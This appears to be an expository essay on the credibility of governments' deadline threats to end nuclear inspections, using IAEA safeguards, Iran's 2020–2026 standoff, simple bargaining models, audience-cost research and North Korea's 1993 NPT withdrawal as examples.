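# Deadline Threats to End Inspections: Their Credibility in Arms Control and AI Agreements

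## What inspections provide and how a state can withdraw them

On 1 December 2020 Iran's parliament passed a law requiring the government to suspend every nuclear inspection that went beyond its basic treaty obligations unless the other parties to the 2015 nuclear deal restored Iran's banking links and oil sales within two months. The Iran Primer, a reference site of the United States Institute of Peace, publishes the full text.

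The law contained a deadline threat, which is a statement that a government will cut verification cooperation on a named date unless it gets what it demands. Verification cooperation is anything an inspected party does to let others check its compliance, such as admitting inspectors, keeping cameras running and sending data. The government that makes the threat is the threatener, and the party it wants something from is the counterpart. The two usually disagree about something larger than inspections (in Iran's case, sanctions), and the inspectors often cannot grant the demand.

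### What inspectors do

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out most of the world's nuclear inspections. In most countries it does so under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to make nuclear weapons, and under Article III they accept checks on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Each of them signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA to implement those checks.

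Inspectors mainly check a state's accounts of its uranium and plutonium. The state reports these accounts to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors visit the plants to see whether the accounts match the material. They count fuel assemblies, weigh and sample uranium, and read the operator's records. Between visits, they rely on equipment. The IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms (2022) describes two kinds of seal: a simple one with a unique number and markings, which shows whether anyone has opened a container, and an electronic one that logs every opening and closing of a fibre-optic loop. Cameras monitor storage halls. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, explained in May 2021 that the agency also had flow meters and online enrichment monitors in Iran.

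Arms control agreements outside the IAEA use other tools. Members of the 1992 Open Skies Treaty flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Under their strategic arms treaties, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their missiles and launchers and used inspections to check the figures.

A safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful use, declared or not, but for two decades inspectors concentrated on the places that states had declared. Around the start of the 1990s, undeclared material and activities came to light in some states that already had such agreements. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a model for the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The model's wording, quoted in *A Retrospective of INFCIRCs 153 and 540*, a training course from the US national laboratory PNNL, rules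 out "mechanistic" checking. Inspectors choose locations selectively to assure themselves that nothing undeclared is there. The protocol is optional, and 135 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified one by May 2023, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024). Iran had only applied it provisionally, from January 2016 to February 2021.

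Almost all inspection work takes place on the host state's territory and with its help. Under the model safeguards agreement, the IAEA announces ad hoc inspections between a day and a week ahead, and the state may send escorts as long as they do not get in the way. A slide deck by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) lists these rules under the remark that inspections are hardly "surprising". The IAEA may make some routine visits without notice, but staff at the site still have to let the inspectors in. It may send camera data directly to Vienna only if the state has agreed. Satellites are the main exception because the host cannot switch them off, but they cannot measure the uranium inside a steel cylinder. A government can therefore end most of what inspectors see by refusing to issue visas or disconnecting monitoring equipment.

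### Why a gap costs more the longer it lasts

If inspectors measure the uranium in a container in March and seal it, they can check the seal in April instead of measuring again. The seal preserves what the IAEA calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where material or equipment has been. If the record lapses, inspectors have to repeat the measurement and trust that the state has shown them everything.

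Monitoring records can continue for a time after inspectors lose access. In February 2021, Iran and the IAEA agreed that cameras at Iranian sites would keep filming while Iran withheld the footage. Grossi reasoned that the IAEA could recover the information later, as long as the recordings survived. But equipment eventually fails if nobody services it. In 1994, the IAEA noted in the case of North Korea that many parts of a verification system, including cameras and seals, need periodic visits by inspectors.

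How much time inspectors have depends on the material. IAEA planners count in "significant quantities", the approximate amount from which they cannot exclude that a state could make a bomb. That is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, meaning uranium with at least 20 percent of the isotope U-235, it is an amount that contains 25 kg of U-235. They also estimate how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a weapon:

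| Starting material | Estimated time to metal weapon parts |
|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, already metal | 7 to 10 days |
| Pure compounds of either, such as oxides | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Either one, still inside irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 3 to 12 months |

The IAEA's glossary assumes for these figures that the workshops exist and that their staff have rehearsed the process. The figures exclude transporting and assembling the device.

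Analysts and diplomats more often speak of breakout time, which is how long a state would need, after deciding to do so, to make enough weapon material for one bomb. Inspections give useful warning only if someone notices the diversion and can react before that time is up. The IAEA decides how often inspectors should look by estimating the time available to catch a step toward a weapon, which it calls detection time. The norm for highly enriched uranium is once a month, according to *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, an Associated Press report published in the Los Angeles Times in November 2026.

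Before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, containing about 265 kg of U-235, or more than ten significant quantities. If a state moved such material the day after a monthly visit, it could, on the IAEA's estimates, turn it into metal parts before the next one. Monthly visits alone therefore offer little protection, and much depends on the seals and cameras that monitor the material between visits. Inspectors also visited Iran far more often than the norm, almost daily until June 2025, according to *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* in The Business Times.

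Once visits and recordings both stop, how much a state could have done unseen depends on the time since the last reliable observation. After two weeks, it could have finished only the quickest conversions in the table. After four months, it could have finished all those that start from plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and possibly one that starts from low-enriched uranium. After a year, even the longest estimate in the table has passed, and inspectors who return can at best find out what happened, too late to warn anyone.

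A gap in inspections is worse if work continues during it, because inspectors can recount old stock against the last measurement but have no baseline for new output. A plant making 120 kg a year of uranium enriched to 20 percent, the minimum that Iran's parliament ordered in 2020, would produce 10 kg in a month, containing 2 kg of U-235. Without monitoring, inspectors would have only the operator's word for that amount. Over a year, the unverified output would contain 24 kg of U-235, just short of a significant quantity. Centrifuge parts are even harder to track, because a state can store them anywhere and assemble them at an undeclared site. Grossi wanted the cameras kept running in 2021 partly to learn exactly how many components Iran had built.

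A long gap in inspections also hurts the inspected state. Under Article 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which the IAEA published as *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974), the Board of Governors, the IAEA's governing body of member states, may report Iran to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify" that there was no diversion. The Board does not have to find that Iran diverted anything, so a state that is innocent but has let the record lapse can be reported just as a guilty one can. The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* that by November 2026, some seventeen months after inspectors last verified the Iranian stock, Grossi was saying he could not rule out diversion, and that the Board had already referred Iran to the Council in September.

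### The steps of withdrawal

Governments seldom end all cooperation at once. The mildest step is to end voluntary measures. A state that has never ratified the Additional Protocol may stop applying it, and a state that granted extra access under a political deal may withdraw that access, though doing so breaks the deal. States can also apply the term "voluntary" too broadly. When Iran announced in February 2021 that it would stop its "voluntary transparency measures", it included a rule on early notice of new facilities that is part of the technical arrangements under its safeguards agreement.

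Whether a state may switch off a surveillance camera depends on why the camera is there. If it was installed only under a political deal, switching it off breaks only that deal. If the IAEA needs it to do its job under the safeguards agreement, the state has a legal duty not to interfere with it. Article 9 of Iran's agreement, for example, requires Iran to take the steps that inspectors need to "effectively discharge their functions". A state can also leave the cameras running but withhold the footage, as Iran did in 2021, which is a partial withdrawal that it can later reverse.

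Barring particular inspectors is more serious in practice, but it is lawful up to a point. The IAEA needs the state's consent to each person it sends. Iran may object to an inspector at any time, including one it accepted years ago, and the article does not require it to give a reason. The IAEA then has to propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board. The model agreement, reproduced by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, contains nearly the same clause, so many other states can also bar particular inspectors.

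The general part of Iran's agreement gives Iran no right to suspend the agreement as a whole. Disputes go to negotiation or to three arbitrators, amendments need both sides' consent, and the agreement stays in force for as long as Iran belongs to the NPT. General treaty law is somewhat looser. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a party suspend a treaty if the text allows it, if all the parties agree, in response to another party's serious breach, or on a few narrower grounds.

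A government can also stop cooperating while denying that it has suspended anything. China Daily's *Iran says still committed to safeguards agreement with IAEA* (2025) reports that Iran's foreign ministry took roughly this position in October 2025. The ministry said Iran remained in the NPT and abided by its safeguards agreement, while taking account of a domestic law that gave its Supreme National Security Council a say. A year later, Iran argued that it did not owe full monitoring while under threat of American attack. The IAEA conceded that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation but kept asking for access.

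The most serious step is to withdraw from the NPT, which Article X allows if a member decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must give three months' notice to all other members and to the Security Council, with a statement of the events. It judges for itself whether the events are serious enough, and no one has to approve. The drafters took the clause from the partial test ban treaty of 1963 and added the notice to the Council and the written statement (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004). These additions make withdrawal more public but no harder in law.

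A safeguards agreement like Iran's ends when the state leaves the NPT. Leaving the IAEA does not end it. When North Korea left the agency in June 1994, the IAEA held that the country's safeguards agreement remained binding, while North Korea claimed a special position that freed it from having to admit inspectors.

A state may therefore legally stop measures it had volunteered, or leave the treaty on three months' notice, but it may not stay in the treaty and shut inspectors out. Shutting them out is still attractive because it avoids the alarm of a formal withdrawal and is easier to undo. The notice period leaves time for diplomacy, and inspectors keep their rights throughout, but it offers limited protection if the state already holds highly enriched uranium, which it could turn into weapon parts within weeks.

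### Deadline threats and their neighbours

A deadline threat has a date, a demand, and an act that the threatener has not yet carried out. In a plain suspension, the act has already happened. Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites after June 2025 without first setting a date for doing so. When it later set conditions for their return, it was bargaining over access that the inspectors had already lost. The other party in such a case can shorten the gap in inspections but has no chance to prevent it.

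A treaty's own expiry date is different again, because the treaty can lapse if talks on an extension fail, without any government having to break a promise or carry out a threat. A member can still use the date to bargain by withholding its consent to an extension. When the NPT entered into force in March 1970, its members knew that they would have to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. They made it permanent in 1995.

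In an ultimatum, the inspecting side demands that a state admit inspectors by a set date or face sanctions, referral to the Security Council or force. If the state does not comply by then, the inspecting side must decide whether to carry out its threat. In a deadline threat, the inspected government sets the date and, when it arrives, must either cut off the inspectors and accept the consequences or let the date pass.

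## When a threat with a date should be believed

### Two decisions on the date

Suppose the date has come and the counterpart has not met the demand. The government that made the threat can carry it out or back down, and either choice costs it something. Call the cost of backing down *a*. It covers mockery from the opposition, anger among generals or party bosses, and a weaker hand in the next dispute. Call the gain from getting rid of the inspectors *b*, and the cost of ending inspections *c*, which might include new sanctions, lost allies or a higher risk of attack. Backing down leaves the government with −*a*, and going ahead leaves it with *b* − *c*. It therefore goes ahead if

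*a* + *b* ≥ *c*.

If *b* = 1 and *c* = 4, in arbitrary units, the government would rather keep the inspectors than lose them. When *a* = 2, the left side is 3 and the threat is empty. When *a* = 4, the left side is 5 and the threat is real. Inspections are worth the same in both cases, but backing down would hurt the government more in the second.

The counterpart has its own sum to do. Let *L* be its loss if monitoring lapses, *D* the cost of conceding, and *p* the threat's credibility, meaning the probability it assigns to the threat being carried out if it refuses. It concedes if

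*p* × *L* > *D*.

With *L* = 5 and *D* = 3, the counterpart concedes only if *p* exceeds 0.6. If it thinks the probability that the threat is real is 0.55, it refuses. If *D* is 6, it refuses even when it is certain that the inspectors will have to leave. A threat must be credible to win a concession, but credibility can't make up for a demand that is too large.

The counterpart usually cannot observe *a*, so its *p* depends on how often governments in this position bluff. Suppose 40 percent of them have *a* = 4 and always make the threat, while the other 60 percent have *a* = 2 and sometimes bluff. If half of the weaker group bluffs, 40 out of every 70 threats are real, or 57 percent, and the counterpart refuses. If only a third of them bluff, 40 out of 60 are real, or 67 percent, and it concedes. Bluffing therefore works only when enough threats are real, and if too many governments bluff,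 the counterpart refuses real threats as well.

A counterpart that concedes also wants to know that the inspectors will stay. After the concession, the government can keep them without backing down, so it only compares *b* with *c*. A government with *b* = 1 and *c* = 4 keeps the inspectors. One with *b* = 5 would carry out its threat even without an audience, which makes the threat believable, but it would also be tempted to take the concession and then expel the inspectors. The threat therefore works as a bargaining tool only where *b* < *c* ≤ *a* + *b*. The government must prefer keeping inspections to ending them, but must also have made backing down so damaging that it would end them anyway if the counterpart refused.

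### Why the threat arouses suspicion

A government that shows how little it minds losing the inspectors makes its threat more believable, but it also raises suspicion, because one obvious reason for a high *b* is that the government has something to hide. It may also have innocent reasons, such as resenting foreigners in its military industries or fearing that what they see will be used to choose bombing targets. The counterpart cannot tell these motives apart by looking at the threat. A union in a wage dispute doesn't have this problem, because nobody thinks worse of it for being willing to strike.

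Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much more suspect. Assume that 20 percent of governments in this position are hiding a weapons programme, that hiders make the threat with probability 0.8, and that the others make it with probability 0.2. Out of 100 governments:

| | Threaten | Do not threaten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a programme | 16 | 4 | 20 |
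| Not hiding one | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All | 32 | 68 | 100 |

Half of the governments that threaten are hiders, so the threat alone raises the counterpart's estimate of the probability that a government is a hider from 0.2 to 0.5. If the government makes no threat, the estimate falls to about 0.06.

Even a credible threat can leave the government less safe than saying nothing if its counterpart has bombers. Suppose the counterpart would lose 10 from a hidden programme and 4 from attacking to destroy one, so that it attacks once it thinks the chance of a programme is above 0.4. If the threat raises its estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, it attacks a government it would otherwise have left alone. Conceding would be worse for the counterpart if governments with hidden programmes would expel the inspectors regardless. It would lose 3 from the concession and still face an even chance of losing 10, for an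 expected loss of 8, compared with 4 from attacking.

The result depends on how much more likely hiders are to threaten than other governments. If harsh sanctions have given all the governments in the table a grievance, and innocent ones threaten with probability 0.4, then 16 of the 48 threateners are hiders. The belief that a threatener is hiding something then rises only to one third, too low to prompt an attack. A state's reputation matters as much. If only 10 percent of governments are hiding something, the original threat rates produce a belief of 0.31, which is also too low, so a state with a clean record can make a threat that would get a suspected state bombed.

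Raising *a* turns an innocent government's bluff into a real threat, but the counterpart's belief that the government is hiding something stays at 0.5, because the same mix of innocent governments and hiders makes the same threat. To lower that belief, the government has to do something most hiders would avoid, such as letting inspectors take extra samples before the date, or leaving the cameras running after it, as Iran did in 2021. If every innocent government that makes the threat offers the extra samples and only a quarter of the hiders do, 4 of the 20 governments that offer them are hiders, and the belief falls back to 0.2.

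But reassurance of this kind also weakens the government's bargaining position, because cameras that keep recording reduce *L*, the counterpart's loss from the lapse. Once *L* drops below 3, the counterpart in the example refuses the demand even if it fully believes the threat. It is hard to see how a government under inspection could both reassure its counterpart and increase the pressure on it.

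### Tying hands and sinking costs

The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the logic of commitment in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). His best-known illustration is the game of chicken, in which two teenagers drive at each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws out the steering wheel, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, note that Schelling and his successors thought democracies were especially able to commit themselves in this way, because a leader who makes a promise in public cannot easily take it back.

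In the model, throwing out the steering wheel means raising *a* until *a* + *b* exceeds *c*. This works whether the driver is timid or brave, because it changes what the driver will do. A costly signal, by contrast, is an act that a party with weaker motives would not find worthwhile, so others can infer from it what the sender's motives already were. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, writes that scholars often confused commitment with signalling until the political scientist James Fearon separated them in the 1990s.

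Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a war of attrition in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down after making a public threat suffers an audience cost, a penalty at home or abroad that grows as the public confrontation goes on. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. In the model, the publicly known balance of power and interests has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both leaders took it into account beforehand. Snyder and Borghard explain that a leader's willingness to let audience costs build up shows how determined he is, and that the costs may also make a less determined leader prefer fighting to retreating. If both sides reach that point before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end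 up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

The value of *a* on the day a threat to inspections is announced is therefore a poor guide to its value on the deadline. A threat made with *a* = 2 is a bluff, but two months of speeches, votes and headlines may raise *a* to 4, making the threat genuine without anyone having decided that it should be.

Publicity can also make it harder for the counterpart to give way. Schelling remarked that a driver who is publicly challenged to a game of chicken and declines has already played. A government that gives in to a public ultimatum loses face as well as whatever it concedes, so the speeches that raise *a* can also raise *D*. If *D* rises from 3 to 5 while *L* stays at 5, no level of credibility is enough to make the counterpart give way, and the threatener has committed itself to an act that will gain it nothing.

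Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to send a costly signal. A leader ties hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later only if he fails to follow through. A leader sinks costs by spending resources in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that he cannot recover whatever happens. In Fearon's model, leaders do not bluff with either kind of signal. A leader who ties hands suffers no penalty if the threat succeeds, because he never has to back down. The obvious way to tie hands is to pass a law requiring the threatened act, and Iran's 2020 law also set criminal penalties for officials who failed to carry it out.

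Sunk costs are harder to find in disputes over inspections. A government might stockpile food and spare parts before the date, spending an amount that makes sense only if it expects sanctions. This is more than a sunk cost, because the stockpile also makes sanctions hurt less and so lowers *c*. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev makes a similar point about military moves, which use up money and also change what a leader will want to do next. He thinks theories that consider only one of these effects miss a good deal. Quek, in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds to the list instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the sender can later bring down. In his experiments, all four kinds improved credibility when the costs were high, but reducible costs did so even when they were low.

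In a survey experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both tied hands and sunk costs made a foreign leader look more resolved, as the theory supposes. Ordinary Israelis responded the same way. But the politicians differed widely in how credible they found the same signal, and their general outlook on foreign policy explained more of the difference than their military or political experience did. There may therefore be no single *p* for "the counterpart", because the same law can convince one cabinet but not its successor.

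### Do leaders pay for backing down?

All of this presumes that *a* can be large, and the most direct evidence that it can comes from surveys. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) ran survey experiments in which respondents judged leaders in invented crises. Respondents disapproved of leaders who made a threat and failed to follow through, across a wide range of conditions. Snyder and Borghard, who criticize the theory, report that the penalty remained high when Tomz took respondents' own policy views into account. Respondents gave inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence as their reasons, as the theory predicts.

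A questionnaire about an invented crisis puts the broken threat right in front of the respondent, whereas a president in a real crisis can change the subject. Snyder and Borghard cite a similar experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz from 2009, in which audience costs shrank dramatically once the president could point to new information that made retreat look sensible. Trager (2024), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, objects that Tomz showed that audience costs exist but did not compare them with the political cost of going to war. In the notation used here, Tomz established that *a* is above zero, but not that it is ever large enough relative to *c* to change a decision. Trager's own two survey experiments measured presidential approval after every outcome, including war, to allow this comparison.

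Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in history. They went through the international crises since 1945 in which a democracy threatened an authoritarian state, and coded those involving the United States by how clear the threat was, whether a show of force came with it, and how the crisis ended. Then they picked cases that ought to have been easy for the theory, with a plain ultimatum or a domestic debate about national honour, and checked whether the people involved behaved as it predicts. Four of them cover the main possibilities:

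| Crisis | What happened | What the theory expects |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis | The authoritarian target backed down | As expected, but by other mechanisms |
| Sino-Indian War | The target stood firm | The target should give way |
| Iran hostage crisis | The threatener backed down and the public punished the leader | The leader should stand firm |
| Suez, 1956 | The threatener backed down and the public did not punish the leader | The leader should stand firm or pay |

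Snyder and Borghard found hardly any sign of the audience-cost mechanism. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them. Voters cared about whether the policy was right and about national honour, and seldom about whether the leader's deeds matched his words. Authoritarian opponents did not reason about the threatener's voters in the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard found no clear case of the most telling kind, in which a public that opposed force heard its leader threaten it and then punished him for not using it. Where audience costs did appear, the public had been hawkish beforehand and had often pushed the leader into making the threat.

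Defenders of the theory reply that this is what one should expect to see. Leaders who would pay heavily for a bluff don't bluff, so the penalty stays out of sight while it does its work. Snyder and Borghard accept the point up to a limit: leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and then anyone can observe what happens to them. I find it difficult to

 say who has the better of this exchange, since a deterrent that works perfectly leaves no trace.

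A similar dispute followed in 2012. In *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis*, Marc Trachtenberg argued from past crises that leaders seldom made commitments that could generate audience costs, that opponents ignored such commitments when leaders did make them, and that other factors explained the outcomes better. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, replied that Trachtenberg had overlooked the theory's development since 1994 and that many of his cases were unpersuasive. Slantchev also denied that the theory links audience costs to democracy, although Fearon's original article uses democracies as its example of states with strong audiences.

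Studies outside military crises suggest that audiences care more about the substance of a policy than about a leader's consistency. Chaudoin (2012) told survey respondents that their leader had broken a trade agreement. Those with a view on free trade, for or against, hardly reacted, and only those with no opinion minded the inconsistency. *Trade Rage* (2021) found that Americans disapproved of a president for threatening tariffs but generally supported him when he backed down, apparently because they did not want to pay the tariffs. In that setting *a* may well be negative. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) concludes that voters judge a leader's competence more than his care for the nation's reputation, and that earlier research overestimated audience costs.

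Statistical work gives the theory more support. Many older studies used a country's democracy score as a stand-in for its audience costs, which Crisman-Cox, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, lists among the obstacles to progress. An earlier version, *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimates these costs directly and finds democracy scores a fair but underwhelming substitute. Higher audience costs for both countries improved the long-run prospects for peace in 80 percent of pairs, partly because states avoided starting fights with opponents whose threats they believed. Countries with a standing rival faced a smaller penalty for backing down.

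For inspections, this means looking at what the threatener's public and elites thought of the inspectors before the threat. If they already wanted the inspectors out, backing down will be politically damaging, whatever words the leader used. If they didn't care, a fiery speech probably adds little to *a*. The problem of suspicion also gets worse if audience costs are usually small, because most governments that carry out such threats must then have a low *c* or a high *b*, and the counterpart has good reason to wonder which.

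### Audiences in autocracies

Many of the governments that come under suspicion hold no competitive elections, but that is not a reason to dismiss their threats. An audience cost requires people who are able and willing to punish the leader, who think retreating after a threat is worse than never having made one, and whom foreigners can see. A politburo or a junta fits this description as well as voters do. Soviet party leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the support of the secret police, and most of them kept their posts. Argentina's junta removed three of its own leaders between 1976 and 1983.

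Whether a leader can be punished for backing down depends on whether he controls the police and appointments. Saddam Hussein controlled both, and he filled high offices with relatives who would have fallen with him, so nobody around him could punish him for backing down. In data on military disputes, democracies are no better at showing resolve than most kinds of authoritarian state. The exceptions are personal dictatorships, some monarchies, and regimes too new or unstable for outsiders to judge. To estimate *a*, a counterpart should therefore ask who could remove the leader and whether they have ever removed anyone.

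### What a date adds

Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises in which Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing found no threat that created a commitment its maker did not already have. Leaders gave vague warnings of "grave consequences" far more often than explicit ones. When they did issue an unambiguous ultimatum, it was almost always because they had already resolved to fight. By that record, a government that names a date has given some evidence that it intends to carry out its threat.

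A date settles when the government will act, but the government can still be vague about which access it will end and what would satisfy its demand. Snyder and Borghard list the excuses that leaders have used to get out of a threat: the other side made concessions on something else, a minor gesture already fulfilled the threat, or circumstances have changed. A government can switch off a few cameras on the day and announce that it has kept its word. This is harder to do if it has said beforehand exactly what will stop.

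Deadlines also affect when people settle. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of American civil cases in which 70 percent settled during the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. It adds that agreements also cluster near the deadline in laboratory bargaining, including experiments that Roth and others published in 1988, and that this result holds up better than most others when the set-up changes. Each side holds out while waiting does it little harm, hoping the other will move first. Two months of silence after a deadline threat are therefore only weak evidence about whether it will work.

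Gneezy and colleagues also tested who gains from a deadline. A proposer offered a responder part of 25 tokens, worth five cents each, and after every rejection had to raise the offer or end the game with nothing for either. Purely selfish and rational players should behave very differently with and without a clock. Without one, the proposer's threat to walk away is empty, since one more token offered always beats zero, and the responder should end up with 24. With one, the proposer can wait until the last second and offer a single token, take it or leave it. The 96 participants were less extreme:

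| Condition | Average accepted offer to the responder (of 25) |
|---|---|
| No deadline | 13.34 |
| Three-minute deadline | 11.48 |
| One-minute deadline | 10.52 |

So the deadline helped the side that could make the last offer, but by less than theory predicts. The games without a deadline bear more directly on credibility, because proposers in them carried out the supposedly empty threat 38 times in 300, or 13 percent. When responders turned down 13 tokens, the game ended in about a fifth of cases, so holding out for 14 left them worse off on average. People do sometimes hurt themselves to avoid giving in, so a counterpart that works out *a* + *b* < *c* is wrong to set *p* at zero.

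When a government sets a deadline, its counterpart may still be the one to make the last offer. Take the threatener with *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 4. On the date, it loses 3 if it carries out the threat and 4 if it backs down for nothing. Any offer worth more than 1 to it will therefore make it stand down, even if that is only a fraction of what it demanded. A counterpart that understands this will wait until the last evening and then make a small offer.

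Bargaining under a tight deadline is risky. In the experiments reported in *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines*, tighter limits had little effect on opening proposals or concessions but led to more failures to agree, especially between pairs whose first proposals were far apart. Governments in disputes over inspections also tend to start far apart.

Another difficulty with inspections is that little happens on the date itself. A trial date or the end of a labour contract changes both sides' position overnight, but when inspectors lose access, the counterpart's loss grows with the gap in the record. Suppose the counterpart would lose 5 from a long lapse but only 1 in the first month. If it expects to settle within that month, it will let the date pass even if it is sure the threat will be carried out, because it would lose less than the 3 it would have to concede. The deadline that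 matters to it comes later, when the gap becomes hard to repair.

### When both sides would rather wait

When the date arrives, the threatener can also postpone it. Suppose that it loses 1 through embarrassment if it postpones, that a deal granting its demand is worth 3 to it, and that it will carry out the threat, at a loss of 3, if the extra time produces no deal. If *h* is the chance of a deal in the extra time, postponing is worth −1 + 3*h* − 3(1 − *h*), which is better than carrying out the threat at once whenever *h* is above one sixth. The counterpart is also happy to wait, because it keeps its inspectors and loses nothing. Both sides can work this out on the day of the announcement, so the counterpart has little reason to treat the date as final.

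The American tariff threats against China show that a deadline can be postponed more than once. As *Trade Rage* recounts, the Trump administration threatened to raise a tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent by 1 January 2019. On 1 December the president postponed the increase until at least early March, and by 25 February he had extended that deadline indefinitely.

An extension also makes the counterpart less sure that the threat is real. Suppose it was 70 percent sure and was still arguing at home over the terms. If a government that means its threat would grant more time in 30 percent of cases, and a bluffer always would, then one extension lowers the counterpart's *p* to 0.41, well below the 0.6 at which it would concede. The inference is weaker if the threatener got something in return, since a serious government might trade an extension that it would not give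 away.

The remedy is to make the date harder to move, which is one reason to write it into law. If the threatener loses 4 instead of 1 by granting an extension, it grants one only when a deal is at least two-thirds likely. But a date that nobody can move is dangerous if the talks need more time. *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011) shows in a formal model that the value of an extension depends on why the talks have stopped. More time helps if the parties are in a deadlock, where concessions have ended for good. It hurts them both if they are stalling and would start conceding again just before the deadline, because it prolongs the wait. A moderate conflict calls for a finite deadline that is some way off. But stalling and deadlock look much the same a week before the date, when nobody is offering anything.

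Governments can sometimes avoid the choice with an interim deal that continues part of the monitoring after the deadline while talks go on. The threatener ends some access on the day it named, so it can claim to have kept its word, and it provokes less retaliation than a full cutoff would. The counterpart keeps the records it would find hardest to rebuild. But the deal also makes *L* smaller, so the counterpart is in less of a hurry to concede. If the deal has its own expiry date, both sides will face the same decision again, with a longer gap in the record.

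## North Korea, 1993 to 2003: a withdrawal stopped one day short

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992, nearly five years late. A month later it sent the IAEA its initial report, the inventory that inspectors use as the baseline for all later checks. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, recounts that the report listed unexpected facilities at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre. The country had built a small reactor of its own and a plant for reprocessing, which means separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. It was also building two much larger reactors, one of which could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year.

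North Korea showed the inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated it all in a single run in 1990. But the inspectors' samples showed that the plutonium did not match the waste supposedly left over from that run, and neither matched the declared history of the fuel. The IAEA concluded that there had been several runs and that North Korea might hold more plutonium than it admitted, whether grams or kilograms.

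The missing waste could settle the question. American satellite images showed two camouflaged structures at Yongbyon of a type usually used to store such waste. Inspectors briefly visited one in September 1992 and saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information suggested that it had a basement. On 9 February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, asked for a "special inspection" of both sites. The safeguards agreement allows special inspections when the information a state provides is inadequate, but the IAEA had never tried one at an undeclared site.

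On 25 February the Board of Governors declared access "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month. (The resolution, reprinted in the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), gives one month, though Fischer says three.) Blix proposed that a team leave Vienna on 13 March. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the NPT.

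### Two clocks

The Board's ultimatum ran out first. North Korea told Blix on 16 March that it could not receive his inspectors, and on 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. On 11 May the Council called on North Korea to comply but did not order it to. The vote was 13 to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most members had been ready to demand more, but China would not agree.

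North Korea's own deadline was 12 June, three months after its notice. It declared that its position would not change until the United States stopped its "nuclear threats" and the IAEA's staff returned to impartiality. It wanted the special inspection dropped and an end to Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise that had just resumed after a suspension. The broader conditions were vague enough for North Korea to decide for itself when the other side had met them.

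This deadline threat was unusual because North Korea had already stopped most of the inspections it was threatening to end. Blix pointed out that the safeguards agreement stayed in force throughout the notice period, but he could not force North Korea to admit inspectors. It did let them in during May to change the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. The legal duty to admit inspectors would therefore lapse in June, along with whatever monitoring still depended on it.

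### What each side got in June 1993

American and North Korean delegations met in New York from 2 June. The fullest account of the last two days is *VOA Note #13*, which the American note-taker, Quinones (2008), wrote fifteen years later. On 10 June the chief North Korean negotiator, Kang Sok Ju, pressed for further concessions and let time pass, hoping that the Americans would give way at the last minute. His counterpart, Robert Gallucci, repeated the American position and claimed he had no authority to change it, a tactic negotiators use to convince the other side that they cannot give way. By evening Kang had won nothing beyond that morning's offer.

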